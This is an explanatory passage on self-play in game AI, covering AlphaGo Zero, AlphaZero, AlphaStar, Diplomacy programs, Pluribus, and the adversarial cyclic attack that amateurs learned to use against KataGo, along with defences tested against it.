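The argument depends on the values being roughly right. At the start of training they are random, and the search can improve on the network only where it reaches finished games. Good estimates should therefore appear first near the end of the game and then spread backward, as they did in the tic-tac-toe table. To guard against bad updates, Silver and colleagues tested each new network in 400 games against the best earlier one, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them. Errors can still survive in positions that self-play seldom reaches, and amateurs later learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained in much the same way.

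The program also needed a source of randomness to replace backgammon's dice. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, and after that it always played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any move but could still reject bad ones. Silver and colleagues stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored the board as it stood, so that every game produced a result.

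### Expert iteration

Researchers at University College London found the same method independently and called it expert iteration (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*). The tree search is a slow "expert" that works out good moves in individual positions, and the neural network is a fast "apprentice" that learns to imitate the expert and to generalize to positions the expert has not searched. The apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a person whose intuition improves through careful study and then makes further study more productive. Their first version, which had no value network, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published.

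They tested the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using a nine-by-nine board. Their experiments separate some of the steps that AlphaGo Zero combines. One experiment compared training the network on the search's visit shares with training it only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, training on visit shares penalizes the network less for preferring the wrong one, so training can focus on decisions that matter.

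Another experiment measured how much a network helps the search. A search guided by the trained policy network won 97% of games against the same search without it. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations let it win only 56% of games against the original plain search. Later in training, the apprentice playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in the run, which would be impossible if each network were only an imperfect copy of the earlier experts.

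Expert iteration also learned faster and more steadily than a policy-gradient method used in the first AlphaGo. Anthony and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends, so its plans don't depend on the current opponent's habits. This may also explain why AlphaGo Zero's training did not cycle through strategies, as simple self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect.

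When both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, the final Hex program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion with hand-written rules for discarding bad moves. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations. A newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it, so they did not claim to have beaten the best Hex program. They estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

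### Results in Go

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored variations that professionals had not known. It was late to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early.

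AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. They rated it in a tournament played at five seconds per move. The tournament also included AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but first trained on human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

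| Player | Began with human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | no | 3,055 |

The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, came within 90 Elo points of the program that had beaten Fan Hui. Search added another 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody can test this prediction directly, and ratings this far apart depend on the players in between. After 40 days of training, the network had still not learned everything the search could find. This gap also explains why training could go on for so long, because the network can learn from the search only while the search finds better moves than the network does alone.

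AlphaGo Zero also beat Master by 89 games to 11 at two hours per player. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". These matches are not a clean test of that explanation. Master started from human games, but it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and fast playouts. AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee owes a lot to its network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of self-play games, switching to a residual network, which lets signals skip layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

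A comparison within the first run comes closer to isolating the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games from the KGS Go server, and it predicted human moves better than any earlier network. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. A network that predicts human moves well also predicts human mistakes, and the game records don't change as the network improves, whereas the search keeps supplying better moves to copy. Tesauro had also found in backgammon that a self-taught network played better than one trained on human moves.

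It is less clear which network was better at predicting who won the professional games. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network was also better at this, but their table shows it with a higher mean squared error than the self-taught network, 0.207 compared with 0.177. Always guessing even chances would give an error of 0.25.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*, describe three main changes:

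- AlphaZero predicts the expected result, with a draw as 0, and not the probability of winning. Go has a winner in every game under the rules AlphaGo Zero used, but strong players often draw in chess.
- It makes no use of symmetry. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from each one. This fails in chess, where pawns only move forward.
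- It updates one network continually and always plays with the latest version, without testing whether it beats the previous best.

All three games used the same settings except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of noise at the root, which depended on the typical number of legal moves in a position. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

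| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days. Still, the result suggests that the general method could make up for the loss of the symmetry trick, and that testing every new network had not been essential. Independent training runs reached similar strength, so the results were not due to luck.

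AlphaZero's success in chess was also surprising because the best chess programs had long used alpha-beta search, not Monte Carlo tree search. Alpha-beta search assumes the best play by both sides, skips moves that cannot affect the result, and judges the current position by the single line of play that remains. Stockfish searched about 60 million positions per second this way, using a fast, largely hand-made evaluation, while AlphaZero searched about 60,000. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), suggests that Monte Carlo tree search suited a neural network better because networks sometimes misjudge a position badly. Alpha-beta search can carry the worst misjudgement up to the root, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

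### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The preprint reported an earlier match of 100 games against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Each program had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical moves, as it normally can. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran with 64 search threads, far more than anyone had tested thoroughly. Its one-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was too small for so many threads. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

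He also objected to the statement that AlphaZero needed only four hours of learning to overtake Stockfish. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the hardware used in the match itself, and said that a fair comparison required running Stockfish on a supercomputer too.

The match in *Science* resolved most of these objections. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the set-up used in the computer championship. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), Stockfish also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and tables of perfect play for endgames. AlphaZero scored 57.5% in these 1,000 games, counting draws as half, compared with 64% in the first match. By the Elo formula, its lead fell from about 100 points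 to about 50. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, so Romstad was right that draws would become more common. The first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but in the *Science* match AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every one it lost.

DeepMind also ran matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a store of prepared opening moves. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White, but AlphaZero won both matches. AlphaZero also won matches that started from common human openings and from the opening positions of the 2016 computer championship.

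AlphaZero and Stockfish are hard to compare on equal hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would be slow without them. AlphaZero used four TPUs in the match, each of which Silver and colleagues compare to a high-end graphics card, although training took thousands of TPUs. When they gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, it still won, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

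Outside groups have since reproduced the method. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists several open-source programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo beat professional Go players after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors. Leela Zero ran on computing time donated by volunteers.

### How much simulation it took

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero need an exact simulator at almost every step. During search, the program uses the game's rules to list the legal moves in a position, to produce the next position each time it extends the tree, and to score any finished game that a simulation reaches. It also uses them to play the chosen move in the actual game and to decide the winner. Only the network's evaluations and the training updates don't use the rules.

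*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates the amount of search in ELF OpenGo's games by multiplying their average length by 1,600 simulations per move, then subtracting 20% for positions the program has already evaluated. If AlphaGo Zero's games lasted about 200 moves, its 4.9 million games contained about a billion moves, and the same calculation gives roughly 1.3 trillion simulated moves in three days. By comparison, TD-Gammon evaluated perhaps two billion positions in its longest training run, at about 20 legal moves per turn.

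The chess figure is similar. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 800 simulations and about 40 milliseconds per move. If each of the 5,000 TPUs worked on one game at a time, they made about four billion moves in total, or about 90 per game counting both sides. At 800 simulations per move, that is more than three trillion simulations.

If each of AlphaGo Zero's simulated moves had taken one second in the physical world, the three-day run would have lasted about 40,000 years. The simulation also has to follow the correct rules, since searching with the wrong ones would produce confident but wrong training targets. Without an exact simulator, a program can try to plan with a model of the rules that it has learned, but the model's errors then affect the search.

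## StarCraft and Diplomacy, where self-play from scratch was not enough

In Go, chess and shogi, both players see the whole board, take turns and rarely have more than a few hundred legal moves. StarCraft II and Diplomacy have hidden information and far more possible actions, and Diplomacy also has seven players. Researchers used self-play to build expert-level programs for both games, but they also needed records of human play.

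### Why StarCraft is hard to learn from nothing

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and produces an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it. AlphaStar shared several of AlphaZero's advantages. The game is zero-sum, every match has a clear result, and the game itself serves as an exact simulator. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent in training.

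StarCraft players see enemy units only when their own units can spot them, so they have to decide what to build without knowing what the opponent is building. A player who always builds the same army is easy to counter, and no single army is best. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares three kinds of unit to rock, paper and scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version can therefore cycle through the same strategies without improving.

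The program also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, because it chooses a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target and the time of its next action. It receives a win or loss only after thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them well.

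AlphaStar has no search to find better moves for the network to copy. It is trained with a policy-gradient method, which can improve a plan the program already tries but can't reinforce one it never tries.

### Learning from human replays

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. They then trained it further on 16,000 wins by very strong players. With imitation alone, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

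Reinforcement learning started from the imitator's weights and continued to use the human games. A penalty discouraged the program's action probabilities from moving far from the imitator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In some games, the program also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay, such as the order of its first 20 buildings and units. This kept it practising strategies it might otherwise have abandoned.

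Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data by adding them one at a time. On their Elo scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" and "elite" bots are rated 418 and 603.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitator's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
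| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

By the Elo formula, the program without human data would score about 18% against the very easy bot. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator, but without the penalty, added only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, so most of the benefit came from keeping the program near human play throughout training.

These tests used one map, one match-up and limited training, so they do not prove that learning from scratch is impossible. DeepMind still thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. That knowledge can come from sources other than recorded games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity, learned without recorded games, but experts designed its rewards and OpenAI simplified some of the rules.

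### A league of opponents

To deal with the circling, DeepMind replaced the single opponent with a league. As its agents trained, they regularly added frozen copies of themselves, and the league grew to almost 900 players. It had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past players.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
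- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

An exploiter's strategy may be useless against other opponents, but it still helps because the main agents have to learn to counter it. After adding copies of themselves to the league, main exploiters always reset to the imitator's weights and league exploiters sometimes do, which lets them look for a different weakness.

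Main agents also choose past opponents by difficulty. Ordinary fictitious play picks all past versions equally often, so it wastes many games on opponents the agent nearly always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead weight each opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against it and p controls how strongly the weighting favours hard opponents. Suppose an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p set to 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and 1% against the easiest.

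The next experiment used no exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column is the agent's win rate against whichever past version it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
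| Half latest version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Simple self-play produced a strong player that kept forgetting how to beat some earlier version of itself. Fictitious play largely prevented this but learned much more slowly. A mixture of the two learned quickly and largely avoided the forgetting. Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised a measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. All of these runs used human data, so they show what the league adds to it but not whether the league could replace it.

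After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's official server. It reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not test whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that humans had already learned to beat earlier StarCraft and Dota 2 programs, and suggest that this was possible because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

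### Why seven players break the guarantee

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. In the usual version, players talk privately before writing their orders. The "no-press" version forbids this, so they can communicate only through their moves.

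If the game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3% and the game is zero-sum. But the guarantee from the first section holds only for zero-sum games with two players. With seven, what one player loses by a mistake may go to any of the others, and two players can combine against one who is following an equilibrium strategy.

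Although only one player can win Diplomacy, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential" to winning. Suppose France and Germany each have a unit next to a province held by a single enemy unit. Either can take the province if the other supports the attack, but the support order must match the attack exactly. "France attacks and Germany supports" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If each player expects to be the attacker, both fail. Brown and Sandholm note that this problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because players who choose strategies from different equilibria are still in equilibrium together.

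### DORA with two players and with seven

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a program could learn Diplomacy through self-play without human data. The program, DORA, trains much like AlphaZero. One network estimates each player's final score from a position, and another proposes plausible actions. Since all players move at once, DORA replaces tree search with regret matching, which looks for an equilibrium among the proposed actions.

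Regret matching simulates the current turn many times. For each action, it adds up the regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the player's current mix of actions. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their new probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0%. The networks learn to predict the resulting mix and the scores it leads to.

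A player can have more than 10^20 possible actions on a turn, so the best ones may never appear among the proposals. In one position, exactly two Austrian actions would wreck France's strong position, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore uses a form of the double-oracle method. It takes actions that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best variation to the proposals.

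DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. It played 26 games against top human players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. DORA was superhuman but far from equilibrium, since it lost more than 85% of its games against opponents trained specifically to beat it. Still, the result shows that self-play from scratch can succeed despite simultaneous moves and a huge number of actions.

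In Diplomacy, which has seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. The strongest earlier opponent, SearchBot, imitated human games and improved its moves by searching over the current turn. It had ranked in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website. The "human-start" agent learned by self-play, starting from networks trained on human games.

| Agents A and B | One A among six B | One B among six A |
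|---|---|---|
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and a second run of DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA and the human-start agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

A single DORA among SearchBots scored somewhat below the average of 14.3%, while a single SearchBot among DORAs got almost nothing. DORA seems to have learned one equilibrium, with its own habits about whom to attack and which unit supports which, while SearchBot follows the equilibrium that people play. Neither agent is simply stronger than the other, and each does badly when alone among players with different habits.

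The second row is the best evidence for this explanation. The two runs of DORA differed only in their random seed, yet each scored far below average among copies of the other. Weak play cannot explain both results. The human-start agent used nearly the same method as DORA and did very well among SearchBots, so the starting point of self-play affects which equilibrium it reaches.

### Why six-player poker was different

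Self-play can work in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em from random play, without human data. It used a method related to regret matching, in which it calculated after each simulated hand how much better or worse one player would have done with each other available action. It could do this because it had access to all six players' strategies. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time.

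Pluribus then played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. If the big blind, the large forced bet that starts each hand, is $100, Pluribus won an average of $4.80 per hand, with a standard error of $2.50. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of $3.20 per hand. Pluribus therefore won both when it was the only program at the table and when its copies held five of the six seats, whereas DORA did well only when its own copies filled the other seats.

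Facebook AI (2019) attributes self-play's success in six-player poker to the players' "limited opportunity" to communicate and collude. A poker player does not need anyone else to make a matching move, so having learned different conventions does less harm. Facebook AI adds that existing self-play algorithms can fail even in very simple games of coordination. No experiment tested this explanation by varying the amount of cooperation in poker, but it fits the results from Diplomacy. Self-play from scratch succeeded in two-player Diplomacy, where the players are opposed, and in six-player poker, but had problems when several players had to cooperate.

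### Staying close to human play

A human start is only a partial remedy, because further self-play can lead away from human conventions. When Bakhtin and colleagues continued training agents without any restraint, the agents became worse at predicting human moves, even if they had started from human games. Their later program, Diplodocus, therefore learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from a fixed model of human play. In the search on each turn, a player maximizes

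expected score − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is the human model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. AlphaStar's penalty has a similar form, but its main purpose was to help the program explore.

Once the search converges, the probability of an action is proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.21 for B. If λ is 0.1, the player still chooses A 89% of the time. If λ is 0.001, it almost always chooses B. But if B's expected score were 0.50, a player with λ = 0.1 would choose A only 31% of the time. The penalty therefore has the most influence when two options are about equally good, as rival conventions often are, and less when one is clearly better.

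During a game, Diplodocus models the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own moves. It can therefore account for fairly human behaviour from the others while choosing its own moves almost entirely for their expected score.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. BRBot, another program in the tournament, was trained against opponents that only imitated people. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

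| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins, each one standard error, are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. In separate games among a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

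### Why self-play does not discover English

Language is an extreme case of the problem of conventions, because almost any word could have had almost any meaning. Suppose two copies of a program need ten signals for ten messages, such as "support my attack" or "stay where you are". They can pair signals with messages in 3,628,800 ways, and every pairing works equally well as long as both copies use it. The reward for success does not favor the pairing that English speakers use. More training will make the copies better at using their own code but no more likely to switch to English.

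Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) recount in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that agents trained by self-play in earlier experiments completed their tasks but used language that people could not interpret. Their program Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. Its language model instead learned from human writing, first text from the internet and then messages from human Diplomacy games. A separate planning module, trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, chooses the moves that the messages should propose. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

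Human examples can help even when they don't cover everything a program needs to learn. *Observationally augmented self-play*, a method from Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, combines self-play with examples of how an existing group behaves. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the examples enlarge the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the group's convention. Language models that play text games against themselves, as in SPIRAL, already know English from pretraining. But rewarding them only for winning doesn't encourage them to keep using it as people do, and in Diplomacy, starting from human play did not prevent self-play from drifting away from human conventions.

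## KataGo, a superhuman Go program that amateurs learned to beat

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it trains a network that guides a Monte Carlo tree search and learns from it. Wu made this training require much less computation, partly by having the network also predict which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Volunteers have generated 106 million training games for KataGo since November 2020, according to its website. Many professionals use it to analyse their games.

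In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat KataGo. They attacked KataGo's strongest network at the time, which had taken the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor to train. They estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

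In self-play, both sides learn, but Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, the "victim", and trained only its opponent, the "adversary". They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but had no access to its weights. The adversary also used tree search, but drew KataGo's moves in that search from KataGo's own network. It could therefore plan around the moves KataGo was likely to make, including its mistakes.

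The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. After reaching the latest version, they gradually increased how much that version searched.

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even ones that cannot survive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed and won on points. The adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of what KataGo's own training took, and won 99.9% of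 games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against this patched version of KataGo. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced a different attack that also works against the unpatched version.

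### The cyclic attack on the board

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A group usually needs two separate enclosed empty spaces, called eyes, to be permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that gradually form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In six sample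 games against KataGo without search, the adversary won all six by more than 100 points, on a board with 361 intersections.

The adversary is otherwise a bad player, and even weak amateurs beat it. KataGo beats people, people beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, in a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

### How much search helps

The adversary used 600 simulations per move in these tests, which Wang and colleagues ran against KataGo without the passing patch.

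| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a standard error of about six percentage points. Search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million simulations it still lost most of its games, despite needing more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Giving the adversary more than 600 simulations didn't help, which suggests that the adversary wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

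### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On the KGS Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. According to a forum post, an online player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level, reported success against KataGo.

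The adversary itself won less often against programs it had not trained on, taking 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers argues in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the work, that even 3.5% shows a flaw. By the Elo formula, a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 or so professionals, but the adversary loses to beginners. Wu also tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another copy of AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

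### Why self-play missed it

Wu thinks that the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point receives information only from the points next to it. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works on a chain of stones, but on a ring the total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. Six liberties could then be counted as twelve, making a group in danger look safe. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea. As evidence, Wu notes that the network evaluates many of these positions correctly once someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded.

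A count that fails on rings rarely affects normal play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. When one does occur in self-play, both players use the same network, so the player outside the ring also evaluates it as safe and doesn't attack it. Training doesn't correct the mistake because the ring survives and the game ends roughly as the network predicted.

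Random moves are unlikely to expose the mistake either. Go lacks the dice that push backgammon players into unfamiliar positions, and surrounding a ring takes many moves that the network rates as pointless. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites research on a broader form of this problem, in which self-play that always begins from the opening position gives the network too little training on important positions deep in the game.

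### Why the convergence guarantee did not help

Go meets the conditions under which idealized self-play converges to an equilibrium, but KataGo was far from one. An opponent won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, an average score of about 0.95 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.95, close to the exploitability of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

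The proofs assume steps that no program can carry out in Go. Fictitious play, for example, requires an exact best reply, and finding one would mean considering every position an opponent could force. Go has about 10^172 possible positions. KataGo's public training run has stored 5.4 billion, and the network has to generalize from them to the rest. Each new version of KataGo only needs to improve on the kind of play its predecessors produced. The adversary is much closer to an exact best reply, and finding it took a separate training run.

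Researchers had some reason to expect KataGo to be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so cycles should matter less among experts. That may be true when strong players face each other, but a weak player with one very effective trick can still beat a strong one.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against adversarial attacks and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

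Wu had already begun the first defence, adversarial training on chosen positions. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started with a cyclic attack under way, 0.08% of them at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo used just 32 simulations per move. But the researchers could restore the adversary's strength by training it further.

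For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, about 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

The third was a vision transformer, a new kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. It should have solved the problem if the only cause was that information had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained the network through self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 simulations per move.

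| Defended program | Simulations per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, yet a new adversary won 65% of games against it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports a 27% win rate against the same network with more search. Wu then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network by making it build a larger, longer ring.

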